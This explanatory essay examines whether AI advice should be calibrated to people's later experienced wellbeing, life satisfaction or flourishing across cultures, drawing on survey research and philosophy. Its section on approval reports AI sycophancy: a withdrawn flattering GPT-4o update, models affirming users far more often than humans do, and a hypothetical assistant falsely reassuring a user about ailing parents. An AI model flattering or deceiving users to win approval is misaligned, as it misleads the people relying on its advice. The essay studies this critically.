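# Whose experienced wellbeing should calibrate AI advice across cultures

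## What it means to base advice on how people's lives turned out

Outcome-based advice draws on whether people who already made a choice, such as changing jobs, marrying, divorcing or emigrating, say their lives went better or worse afterwards. Economists and psychologists have gathered such reports for decades, mostly in a few rich countries, by asking large numbers of people how they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. The proposal to base AI assistants' answers on these reports is newer. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn to generate text by training on large amounts of it. Developers then adjust the models by rewarding the answers that raters or users prefer, normally without considering how those users fare a year later.

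Suppose a 29-year-old in Nairobi asks an AI assistant whether to take a better-paid job in another city, which would mean moving away from ageing parents. A friend would answer from temperament and the few cases they know. An assistant could in principle draw on thousands of people who faced a similar choice, but only if somebody followed those people, asked them the right questions and had grounds for thinking their lives are relevant to this one.

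### How many people ask

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, counted such requests on its own service in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out those in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as "Should I take this job?", but not general questions about, say, the job market. About 38,000 conversations (6%) qualified, and 76% of these fell into four domains: health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). The researchers classified each conversation by its most prominent topic, so they would probably count the Nairobi question under career, and the tally would not show that it also involved the parents.

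Anthropic found that some users said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran with outside researchers, a Stanford group found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied.

Claude's users don't represent people in general, but advice is also among the most common reasons for using AI in broader surveys. The research firm GWI surveyed more than 240,000 people in 54 large economies, and 37.8% of those who use AI gave "getting advice on problems" as a reason, second only to finding information (Kemp, *Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report*, 2026). That answer covers household repairs as well as relationship problems.

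Most generative AI users live outside the countries that supply most of the evidence on how life choices turn out. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in early 2026, with 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. These figures imply that about four-fifths of working-age people, and roughly seven in ten users, live in the South.

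### The terms and the questions behind them

*Experienced wellbeing* is how people feel while they are living their lives. Surveys measure it by asking about the present moment or the day before. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for official statistics, publishes recommended wording. In its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), respondents rate from 0 to 10 how much of the time yesterday they felt happy, then worried, calm and sad. A time-use diary gives more detail, because people log each activity and answer "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" on a scale from −3 to +3. Interviewers should record answers about yesterday even if it was unusual, such as the day of a funeral or a payday, because unusual days average out across thousands of respondents. For that reason the OECD advises against the "yesterday" questions in surveys of fewer than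 2,000 people. An adviser would learn very little from one user's answer about a single day.

*Life evaluation* is a person's overall judgment of their life, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. Life satisfaction is one form of it, and the standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The OECD recommends this question for surveys with room for only one item. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that close to 90% of OECD countries collected life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys by 2023. The two measures can move in opposite directions. A better job might raise the Nairobi user's rating of life as a whole while evenings alone in a rented room make most days feel worse.

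*Flourishing* is a broader standard that includes health, meaning, character, relationships and material security as well as happiness. No single question covers it, so surveys use separate questions for its parts, such as "How satisfied are you with your personal relationships?" or one about how worthwhile people find the things they do. Theories of wellbeing differ on which parts belong on the list.

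*Outcome-based evidence* is data on how people's lives went after a choice or event, as opposed to what they wanted or expected. A simple way to collect it is to ask another OECD question, "Overall, how satisfied with your life were you one year ago?", alongside the question about today. If someone moved during that year, their two answers describe life before and after the move. But the first answer relies on memory, which regret or relief about the move can influence. A panel survey, which returns to the same people every year, records the first answer before anyone knows how the move went. Even in a panel survey, people who move differ from people who stay, and a rise in satisfaction after moving may have some other cause.

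*Calibration* means adjusting an adviser's predictions until they match the outcomes people report. Suppose an assistant tells a thousand people considering a move to expect a life satisfaction of 7.5 a year later, but their average answer to the standard question is then 6.8. The predictions were 0.7 too high, and the developers should lower them. A survey can test the movers' own predictions in the same way if it asks them beforehand, "How satisfied do you expect to be a year from now?" Matching the overall average is not enough, because the predictions could still be too high for Kenyans and too low for Canadians.

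### Approval, stated wants and later lives

Developers could fit an assistant to what users approve of at the moment, to what they say they want, or to how their lives later go. Approval is by far the easiest to collect, since a thumbs-up button is enough, but it also rewards *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew it because it was too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A later OpenAI post said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, one of several changes that may together have tipped the model toward sycophancy. According to the company, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding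 sycophancy in check".

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In their experiments, a single exchange with a sycophantic model left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the 2025 preprint, the exchange also raised their trust in the model, so a developer who tracks user approval has an incentive to leave the flattery in.

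Anthropic also measured sycophancy in its guidance conversations. A classifier found it in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% where users pushed back against Claude and 9% where they did not, and users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic built training scenarios from these patterns, and Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half as much sycophancy in relationship conversations as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The company does not credit the drop to the new data, because so much else changes between models. A low rate also does not make the advice good, since an assistant can be frank with the Nairobi user and still be wrong about the move.

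A shopping experiment shows how far approval can drift from results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define a user's utility as the sum of what follows from a decision:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, θ is the user's preferences, r is the reward at that moment, and γ is a discount that shrinks distant rewards. A rating at the end of a conversation reflects the U that the user expects, which the assistant has just influenced, so the assistant can earn a high rating by making the user hopeful. The remedy is to show raters the consequences before they rate. During training, the researchers used a second model to simulate those consequences, and they simulated the raters too.

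They then tested the results on 200 people, who had to buy a product with a required feature and relied on a chatbot to learn what each item offered. One chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. Right after deciding, participants rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's held at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second, a large difference that the immediate ratings had not shown. But participants could find out within minutes whether a television had the required resolution. Advice about taking a job in another city is harder to assess this way, because there is no specification to check and the consequences take years to appear.

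Asking people what they want seems more respectful than counting clicks, and it can reach a much wider range of people than the outcome surveys do. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an automated interviewer asked 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears for AI. But Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, a paper from researchers at universities and AI companies, point out that preferences and wellbeing frequently diverge, since people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. A want can also contain a forecast. If the 29-year-old says "I want the job because the money will take the worry out of my life", other people's experience can test whether money tends to do that. But "I want to be there when my father is ill" states what matters to the user, so other people's experience cannot test it and no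 survey average overrules it.

How people's lives turn out is the hardest of the three to observe. Anthropic concedes that chat transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterwards, and proposes follow-up interviews to find out. Trials that follow people up are rare. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes one, conducted in Britain.

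Another objection, this one of principle, is that an assistant that steers people toward whatever raised satisfaction scores elsewhere may impose somebody's idea of a good life on them. Laukkonen and colleagues take this danger of paternalism seriously and answer that users and communities should decide which goals a system pursues. On that view, the Nairobi user could choose whether to hear how things went for others. This answer works only if the assistant says which outcome it is predicting, because people cannot consent to a standard they do not know about.

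### Culture, and why studies count countries

Culture here means the shared expectations and habits that shape how people live and how they judge whether a life is going well, including what a grown child owes a parent. Researchers seldom measure it directly. They compare countries instead, largely because statistical offices draw national samples and a respondent's country is always recorded, while religion or class may not be. These comparisons mix the effects of culture with those of other differences between countries. If moving away from parents hurts more in Kenya than in Denmark, the reason could be that Kenyans feel a stronger duty to their parents or that fewer Kenyan parents have a pension.

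A national average also hides differences within a country. Kenya's average combines Muslim traders on the coast with Pentecostal farmers in the highlands, and Nairobi lawyers with office cleaners. It also represents migrants poorly, since a Kenyan nurse in London counts toward the British average. The OECD recommends that surveys record location and migrant status alongside wellbeing, but this helps only where enough people from each group have answered.

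Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely depending on who and what is counted. Kemp reports that 97.5% of Kenyan respondents to the GWI survey had used AI in the past month, the highest share of all 54 economies. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was 8.1%, about half the world average, as reported in Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average*. These figures can both be right, because GWI surveys people who are already online and counts AI features inside other software, whereas Microsoft estimates how many of all people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product. If Microsoft's figure is right, a representative survey of Kenyans would consist mostly of people who never ask an assistant anything, and the 29-year-old who does may not be much like them.

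### What the Nairobi question requires

To answer from evidence, an adviser has to make a series of judgments, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer:

1. Which outcome counts: how the user's days feel, how the user rates life as a whole, or something wider. The parents' wellbeing may belong in the sum too.
2. Whether a 7 out of 10 from a Kenyan means the same as a 7 from a Dane.
3. Whether a finding about job moves in, say, Germany holds where parents may depend on their children's earnings.
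4. How much weight the user's own expectation of the move deserves against the reports of people who have already moved.
5. Whose reports to use. Kenyans in their late twenties with ageing parents would be a close match, but a survey may contain a few dozen of them or none.
6. What the language model assumes before anyone gives it data. It will produce an answer about Kenyan family life regardless, and the answer may owe more to American advice columns than to anything Kenyans have reported.
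7. How to get from a group to a person. If 60 movers in 100 end up more satisfied, the user needs to know what went wrong for the other 40.
8. How to find out afterwards whether the advice helped, which means asking the people who stayed as well as those who left.

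## Deciding what counts as a good outcome

Whether a choice turned out well can depend on which question researchers put to the people who made it. The psychologists Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe a survey of 1,018 working women in Texas. The divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than the married women, but they reported slightly better moods over the course of a day. An assistant calibrated on life satisfaction would lean, very faintly, against divorce, and one calibrated on daily mood would lean the other way. (Neither comparison shows what divorce does to anyone, since women who divorce differ in other respects from women who stay married.)

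Developers who choose a measure of wellbeing take a position, knowingly or not, on the old question of what makes a life good for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the standard answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Two other answers fit awkwardly into that scheme: life satisfaction, which survey researchers usually choose, and value fulfilment, which the philosopher Valerie Tiberius defends.

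### Adding up moments

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The attraction is plain enough: if a promotion or a marriage never brings someone any enjoyment, it is hard to say how it has been good for them. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the view its best-known modern form in 1789, valued pleasures by how intense they are and how long they last. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, turned that idea into a formal measure. They start from *instant utility*, meaning how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, with a neutral feeling at zero. Then they lay down conditions for combining moments:

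- Adding a stretch of neutral time leaves the total unchanged.
- Improving how someone feels at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that these conditions hold only if the total has this form:

Total = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the feeling at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and turns a neutral feeling into zero. The formula needs v because raw ratings may only rank feelings, so the step from 2 to 3 might not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. If the steps are equal, v is unnecessary and the total is the area under the curve.

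This sum depends heavily on how long each experience lasts. Suppose the Nairobi user moves away and each month spends 80 mildly lonely evening hours in a rented room and 4 happy hours visiting home. The visits make up for the evenings only if they are, on average, at least 20 times as pleasant as the evenings are unpleasant.

People tend to judge a past experience by its worst and last moments, with little regard for how long it lasted. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, participants held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 seconds more. Similarly, colonoscopy patients'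 later ratings of the procedure correlated with the average of the worst moment and the last moments (0.67), but hardly at all with how long it took (0.03).

Kahneman concluded that a record of moments is better evidence of how a period went than a memory of it. He called the total calculated from such a record "objective happiness" because a fixed rule computes it from subjective reports. The Texas survey collected such a record with a diary of the previous day. On a scale from 0 to 6, the women's enjoyment averaged 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when the only thing they were doing was dealing with their boss. Figures like these could help someone weighing a job with a long commute.

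Adding up happiness over a life ignores the order in which it comes. Some philosophers object that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that goes downhill, even if both contain the same amount of happiness. Kahneman and Riis reply that the order of events matters only through the feelings it produces, which the total already includes. If a woman of 60 was much happier in one decade than in another, they see no compelling reason to care which came first. More data would not settle this disagreement.

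The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without the person knowing that they weren't real. Most people say they would refuse. An assistant could do something similar on a small scale by telling the Nairobi user every week that the parents are coping well when they are not. As long as the user never finds out, a strict hedonist has to count the reassurance as good for the user, whatever it does to the parents. Hedonists can answer that our attachment to truth and real friendship is a habit that brings more pleasure in the long run, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case.

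Kahneman and colleagues meant the formula for cases where someone has already decided, on other grounds, that experience is a relevant standard, and they never claimed that pleasure is all that matters.

### Judging life as a whole

In 1999 Kahneman treated life satisfaction as a flawed indicator of objective happiness. He withdrew this part of his position in a later chapter with Riis, on the grounds that evaluations influence decisions and that "people care deeply about the narrative of their life". In a 2018 interview he went further and said that being satisfied with the story of their lives is much more important to people than being happy in the moment.

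The best argument for using life satisfaction is that it lets people decide for themselves what matters in their lives and how much. A user who puts up with dull evenings to pay a brother's school fees may rate their life 8 out of 10, and a mood diary would not show why. Life satisfaction may also predict what people do next, as memory seems to. In a study of holidays that Kahneman and Riis cite, people's remembered enjoyment predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip, but the enjoyment they reported during it did not.

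That second point also gives a reason for doubt, because the cold-water participants were acting on memory too, and it led them to choose more pain. A satisfied person may also be mistaken about the facts, like the user with the falsely reassuring assistant. Some philosophers argue that the life satisfaction view is a kind of desire theory, because being satisfied with one's life means judging that it matches what one wants from it overall.

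### Wants and values

Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On this view, the experience machine fails because someone who wants to write a novel gets only the impression of having written one. Economists took up the theory because they can observe choices more easily than they can measure feelings.

Philosophers have refined the desire theory of wellbeing in response to difficult cases. Derek Parfit imagined a free, harmless drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy. If every satisfied desire counts, taking the drug keeps making life better. Most desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and few people want a life of cravings. In another case, an orphan raised in a monastery can stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses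 to stay without knowing what the other lives are like. This satisfies his strongest desire about his whole life, yet he might well have been happier outside.

Desire theory is usually repaired by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This brings it close to outcome-based advice, since reports from former monks who became gardeners are exactly the information the orphan lacks. But John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her, while others conclude that the theory is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors Aristotle's view that we desire things because we believe they are good, which would mean that satisfying the desire is not what makes them good.

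Tiberius starts from values, the things people both feel drawn to and endorse on reflection, such as being a reliable child or doing skilled work. On this account, a life goes well to the extent that someone fulfils values that suit them and that they can pursue together over time. This suits an adviser, who can ask the Nairobi user which commitments matter most and whether the new job leaves room for them. It also explains why a passing craving counts for little. But the encyclopedia's objection applies to any theory based on a person's own attitudes or values, because someone can value the wrong things when they don't know better, as the monk may.

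### Lists of goods

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. This view most easily explains why the monk and the grass-counter may be missing something. Flourishing surveys work in a similar way. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a common scheme in which happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships are ends in themselves and financial security is only a means to them.

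The standard complaint about a list of goods is that it is elitist, because it lets a philosopher or survey designer decide that chess improves the life of someone bored by it. A hybrid theory weakens the complaint by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Another reply is that the list can include autonomy. The encyclopedia adds that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so one can believe that a person is wasting their life and still believe that nobody may interfere.

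For an adviser, the more immediate problem is how to weight the domains. If a move improves someone's finances but damages their relationships, the list provides no way to weigh one against the other. Ruan and colleagues propose that gains in one domain should not hide serious losses in another, but they have not tested any weights, and someone would still have to decide how large a loss counts as serious.

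### How much the choice changes the answer

The most detailed evidence concerns money and comes from the United States. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey from 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible), and said whether they had experienced various feelings the day before. Ladder ratings rose with income across the whole income range. People in households above $120,000 a year rated their lives 0.23 points higher than those between $90,000 and $120,000, who rated theirs 0.23 points higher than the next group down. Reports of happiness, sadness and worry improved with income up to about $75,000, then levelled off.

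Matthew Killingsworth contradicted the second finding in 2021. He had used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, on a sliding scale, and average happiness kept rising with income well past $200,000. The two sides then reanalysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that happiness does level off, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope against the logarithm of income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to a statistically negligible 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed (1.33 and 1.21), and among the happiest people it became steeper.

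They attribute the earlier result to the use of yes-or-no questions, which cannot distinguish a fairly happy person from a very happy one. Respondents with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on positive feelings, which left little room for higher scores. The questions in effect measured unhappiness, much as an easy memory test can detect dementia but cannot rank healthy people.

So for most people, daily happiness keeps rising with income above $75,000, contrary to the popular belief that it stops there. Later evidence points the same way. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, Killingsworth has since compared a large American sample with two groups of very wealthy people and found happiness still rising. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, links national income to both everyday feelings and life satisfaction,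 between countries and within them over time, but does not present the link as causal.

The effect is small, however. In the app data, the correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income is 0.09, and median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between households with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. These figures also compare different people at one time, so they don't show how a raise would affect any one person. In some data, income still looks more closely tied to how people evaluate their lives than to how they feel. Among the Texas women, income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction and 0.05 with enjoyment over the day.

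For the Nairobi question, how money compares with other circumstances matters more than the effect of money alone. Kahneman and Deaton estimated how several circumstances compare with a high income, which they set at $4,000 a month or more. The table below shows the size of each harm, where 1 would exactly cancel the benefit of the high income.

| Circumstance | Positive feelings | Worry and sadness | Stress | Ladder |
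|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for an elderly or disabled relative or friend | 0.49 | 1.02 | 2.99 | 0.25 |
| No contact with friends or family the day before | 7.13 | 2.10 | 3.73 | 0.75 |

A well-paid life without company still comes out slightly ahead on the ladder, but far behind on every measure of feeling. The figure of 7.13 is so large partly because income made little difference to positive feelings in this survey, and partly because the questions about company and feelings were both about the previous day. These ratios can't be assumed to hold in Kenya, but they show that an adviser could use the same dataset to recommend the job or warn against it, depending on which column it used. The row on caring shows a similar difference, since looking after a parent makes a person's days much worse but lowers their rating of their life only slightly.

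Country rankings also depend on the measure. In the same article, the United States ranks ninth of about 150 countries on the ladder and fifth for happiness the previous day, but 33rd for smiling and 89th for freedom from worry, and its people report the fifth-highest level of stress. Gallup's surveys have repeatedly placed Latin American countries such as Paraguay and Panama at or near the top for positive feelings, while Finland and Denmark lead on life evaluation. If a Paraguayan asks about emigrating to Denmark, the two measures may well rank the countries differently, even if Paraguayans and Danes use the scales in the same way.

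Kahneman and Riis argue that experience should decide comparisons of wellbeing between populations. They ask readers to imagine one population that is dissatisfied but consistently cheerful and another that is satisfied but usually sad or angry, and they expect most people to think the cheerful one better off. They suggest that the French, who report much lower life satisfaction than Americans, might have better days because they have more leisure. They had no data to test this hypothesis. They are less sure that experience should take priority over satisfaction within a single country, since dissatisfaction can drive political movements even when people's days are pleasant.

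### Which feelings, and whose

Choosing experience over evaluation leaves open which experiences to count. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford University, distinguishes the feelings people have from those they would like to have, or *ideal affect*. Comparing groups of students, Tsai and colleagues found that European Americans wanted excitement and enthusiasm more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and wanted calm less. A life that many people in Hong Kong would not choose would then score higher on an index that favors excitement. The OECD's questions cover both happiness and calm, so an adviser could weight them differently for different users, though somebody would have to choose the weights.

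Whose wellbeing to count is also open to dispute. Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida developed a questionnaire in Japan for what they call *interdependent happiness*. Its items include whether the people around the respondent are happy too, and whether the respondent can do as they like without causing trouble for others. The psychologist Kuba Krys and colleagues, who compared fifty countries, argue that measuring a society's happiness by personal life satisfaction assumes an individualist outlook, and that in many places the family is a better unit. If the Nairobi user thinks this way, the parents' loneliness after the move is part of the outcome, and a survey of only the movers will miss it.

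Krys and colleagues also suggest that the ideal of being as happy as possible is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that people elsewhere often prefer a moderate amount of happiness. Older traditions offer some support. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Buddhists have understood flourishing as liberation from craving, while Confucians stress harmony and obligations to others, and neither view is easy to express as a total of experienced wellbeing over time.

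People may also apply different norms when they describe their feelings. Kahneman and Riis cite a study by Shigehiro Oishi in which Japanese-American students reported lower wellbeing than white American students when they looked back over a period, but about the same when they reported their feelings in the moment. This suggests that much of the cultural difference may arise when people summarize their feelings, though students at American universities are a narrow basis for conclusions about Japan.

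### Whether wellbeing itself differs

People in different cultures disagree about the good life, but this does not prove that what is good for them differs. Two societies can also disagree about what causes malaria, and at most one of them is right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of wellbeing are universalists, meaning they think a single account of wellbeing holds for everyone. Such an account can still allow for cultural variation, because it has to explain both which things are good for people and what makes them good. A hedonist can say that leaving one's parents is worse for a Kenyan than for a Dane because the Kenyan will feel more guilt. On this view, wellbeing is the same thing for both people, though its causes differ. A desire theorist can go further and say that different things make up a good life for each of them because they want different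 things, but that those things are good for the same reason, which is that they satisfy the person's desires. Much of what Tsai and Krys describe fits one of these patterns.

Relativists think the standard itself depends on the culture. They can object to the comparison with malaria because doctors have tests that settle their disputes, whereas every theory of wellbeing ultimately rests on people's considered judgment. If thoughtful people in two traditions still disagree after hearing all the arguments, there may be nothing further to appeal to. But relativists then have to say which culture a person belongs to, and the Kenyan nurse in London could belong to at least two. Relativism also implies that a daughter who rejects her community's view of what daughters owe is wrong about her own good simply because she is outnumbered, which is hard to believe. The encyclopedia does mention philosophers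 who reject a single account for everyone, but the divisions they propose are between adults and children, humans and other animals, or disabled and non-disabled people, not between cultures.

Pluralists accept several real goods and deny that there is one correct way to rank them. Laukkonen and colleagues take this position, saying that developers can anchor to values that recur across many cultures, including safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and taking part in a moral community. They add that not everyone accepts even these values and that interpretations differ widely. A pluralist can hold that a Kenyan who stays for their parents and a Dane who moves away for work are both living well. But pluralism gives less guidance in exactly the cases people ask about, where relationships and agency conflict.

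Surveys can show what people value and how they feel, but they cannot settle whether a universalist, a relativist or a pluralist is right about what counts as a good outcome, because all three could accept the same data. A universalist would have an assistant predict the same kind of outcome for every user, a relativist would have it use the standard of the user's community, and a pluralist would have it report several outcomes and let the user rank them. Reporting several outcomes requires the fewest contested assumptions.

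### When people adapt to too little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a problem with both wants and happiness reports. People who have lived with deprivation often limit their hopes to what seems possible and may then say they are content. Philosophers call the results *adaptive preferences*. The orphan monk is a gentle example. A harsher one is a woman who has never been allowed to work outside the home and says she does not wish to. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should look at what people are actually able to do and be, such as whether they can read, move about safely or earn a living, and not only at how satisfied they feel.

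If women who stayed in restricted lives report satisfaction, an assistant calibrated on their reports will tell the next woman that staying tends to turn out well. But people's reports can diverge from their actual conditions. Across 18 rich Western countries, Kahneman and Riis found that average self-rated health had a correlation of 0.85 with average life satisfaction and practically none (−0.03) with adult life expectancy. The French rated their own health much lower than Americans rated theirs, yet lived three years longer. Sen worries about the reverse case, in which people report contentment despite bad conditions, and the same gap between reports and conditions would allow that too.

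However, people's adaptation to low income is far from complete. In Kahneman and Deaton's American data, 38% of people with less than $1,000 a month reported worry and sadness on a day without a headache, twice the share among those with $3,000 or more. On a day with a headache, the figures were 70% and 38% respectively. Reports of happiness are therefore weak evidence that a restricted life is good for someone, but reports of misery are still strong evidence that something is wrong.

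One objection to discounting people's stated contentment is that it means claiming to know better than they do, as colonisers, husbands and officials often have. This objection has force, especially when the adviser is software from a company in another country. But an adviser can doubt a person's report without overriding their choice. An adviser who suspects that the monk would enjoy gardening can still do no more than describe the garden, put him in touch with former monks and accept his answer.

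### The case against relying on preferences alone

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that preferences not only differ from wellbeing but are also unstable, because circumstances and technology keep reshaping them, and often conflict with a person's longer-term good. They also reject treating a user as an isolated set of wants, since a person's flourishing is hard to separate from their family's. They think developers should treat preferences as evidence about values, not as the target to train for. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments of its own, so its claims depend on other people's evidence.

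The cold-water experiment is clear evidence for the first claim, though it involved only a few dozen people and about a minute of pain, not a decision about where to live. It also suggests a milder remedy than giving up on preferences. When Kahneman and colleagues described the two kinds of trial side by side as hypothetical options, people almost always preferred the shorter one, so their preferences matched the better outcome once they could compare. This favours giving users better information about outcomes, and does not support an assistant that pursues the better outcome against their wishes.

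The instability of preferences is a weaker argument against using them, because happiness reports are unstable too. People evaluate their lives from memories that poorly reflect how long experiences lasted, and their moods vary from day to day. Rejecting preferences because they shift would mean rejecting much of the outcome data as well.

Laukkonen and colleagues also rely on preferences more than they intend. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users should choose the system's goals, but that choice is itself a preference, and the monk would presumably choose an assistant that helped him be a better monk. They leave open when an AI may resist what a user says they want. They also acknowledge that they are not neutral between cultures and that any call for alignment has a cultural vantage point. They want developers to anchor to values that at least do not preclude liberty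 and pluralism, while recognizing that some traditions rank collective stability higher.

They also decline to choose among the theories of wellbeing, expecting virtue, achievement, satisfaction and pleasure to reinforce one another. Often they will, but the Texas women and the Americans caring for relatives show that the measures can diverge, and people disproportionately seek advice on decisions where they do. An assistant could tell the Nairobi user separately what movers reported about their days, their lives as a whole and their families, though which of the three it mentions first may still sway the decision.

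## Checking that wellbeing ratings can be compared across countries

Two people who are doing equally well can rate their lives differently in a survey. If Kenyans who moved for work rate their lives 6 on average and Danes who did the same rate theirs 8, the Danes may have fared better, or they may use higher numbers for the same level of wellbeing. An adviser that pools ratings from several countries has to work out which is true, though the answer matters much more for some kinds of advice than for others.

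### Why the same feeling can produce different numbers

Words for happiness differ in meaning between languages. English speakers can be "happy" about something small, while the nearest French, German and Russian words describe a rarer state, according to research that Oishi (2018) reviews in *Culture and Subjective Well-Being*. In 24 of 30 countries, including Kenya, dictionaries give good luck or fortune as a meaning of happiness. Researchers studying Chinese, Vietnamese and Laotian refugees in Canada dropped a question about feeling "on top of the world" because they could not translate it.

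Even with a perfect translation, people differ in how they use numbers, and psychologists call these habits *response styles*. In one study, Koreans were more likely than Americans to agree both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. In another, Americans chose the ends of a scale more often, and the middle less often, than Taiwanese and Japanese respondents. Some people use only a few round numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) shows that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this, and that ignoring the habit understates how much education and income contribute to life satisfaction. School marks may reflect similar customs. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that links countries' pass marks to their average wellbeing ratings.

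Differences in how often people choose extreme answers explain little of the well-known gap in life satisfaction between Americans and Japanese. On a five-item questionnaire, Americans scored 0.81 standard deviations above Japanese respondents. When Oishi recoded the seven answer options into three, so that mild and strong agreement counted the same, the gap was still 0.79. The recoding didn't shrink a larger gap between Chile and Japan.

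Modesty is harder to rule out. Americans tend to answer "How are you?" with "Great!", where many East Asians would say "So-so", and people may answer surveys the same way. Researchers can check by asking people's friends to rate them. In one study, American students got higher satisfaction ratings from their friends than Japanese students did, which suggests that the difference is real. But in another study, Japanese people's friends rated them about half a standard deviation more satisfied than they rated themselves. And when researchers compared European and East Asian Canadians, the gap disappeared once they adjusted for a general tendency to rate everyone, including oneself, favourably.

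People also judge their lives against those of others, and they tend to report lower wellbeing when their neighbours are richer. Living among richer people may really make them miserable, or they may only expect more from a life they would call a 7. Researchers can't tell which from the rating alone.

### What the ladder question brings to mind

Gallup's World Poll and the World Happiness Report use the *Cantril ladder*, the question about the best and worst possible life that Kahneman and Deaton analysed. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question. Participants then described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them and said which level they would like to reach.

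With the original wording, 17.3% of the words participants used appeared in standard dictionaries of terms for power and money. Removing the image of a ladder lowered that share by 6 percentage points, and removing both the ladder and the words "top" and "bottom" lowered it by 10.3 points. When 10 stood for "the most harmonious life", only about 5% of the words concerned power or money, and people wrote more about family, friends and balance. Fewer than a third of participants chose 10 as their preferred level, which averaged 8.4 with the ladder and 8.9 without it. An adviser that assumes everyone who rates their life an 8 needs to improve it would misread some of these people.

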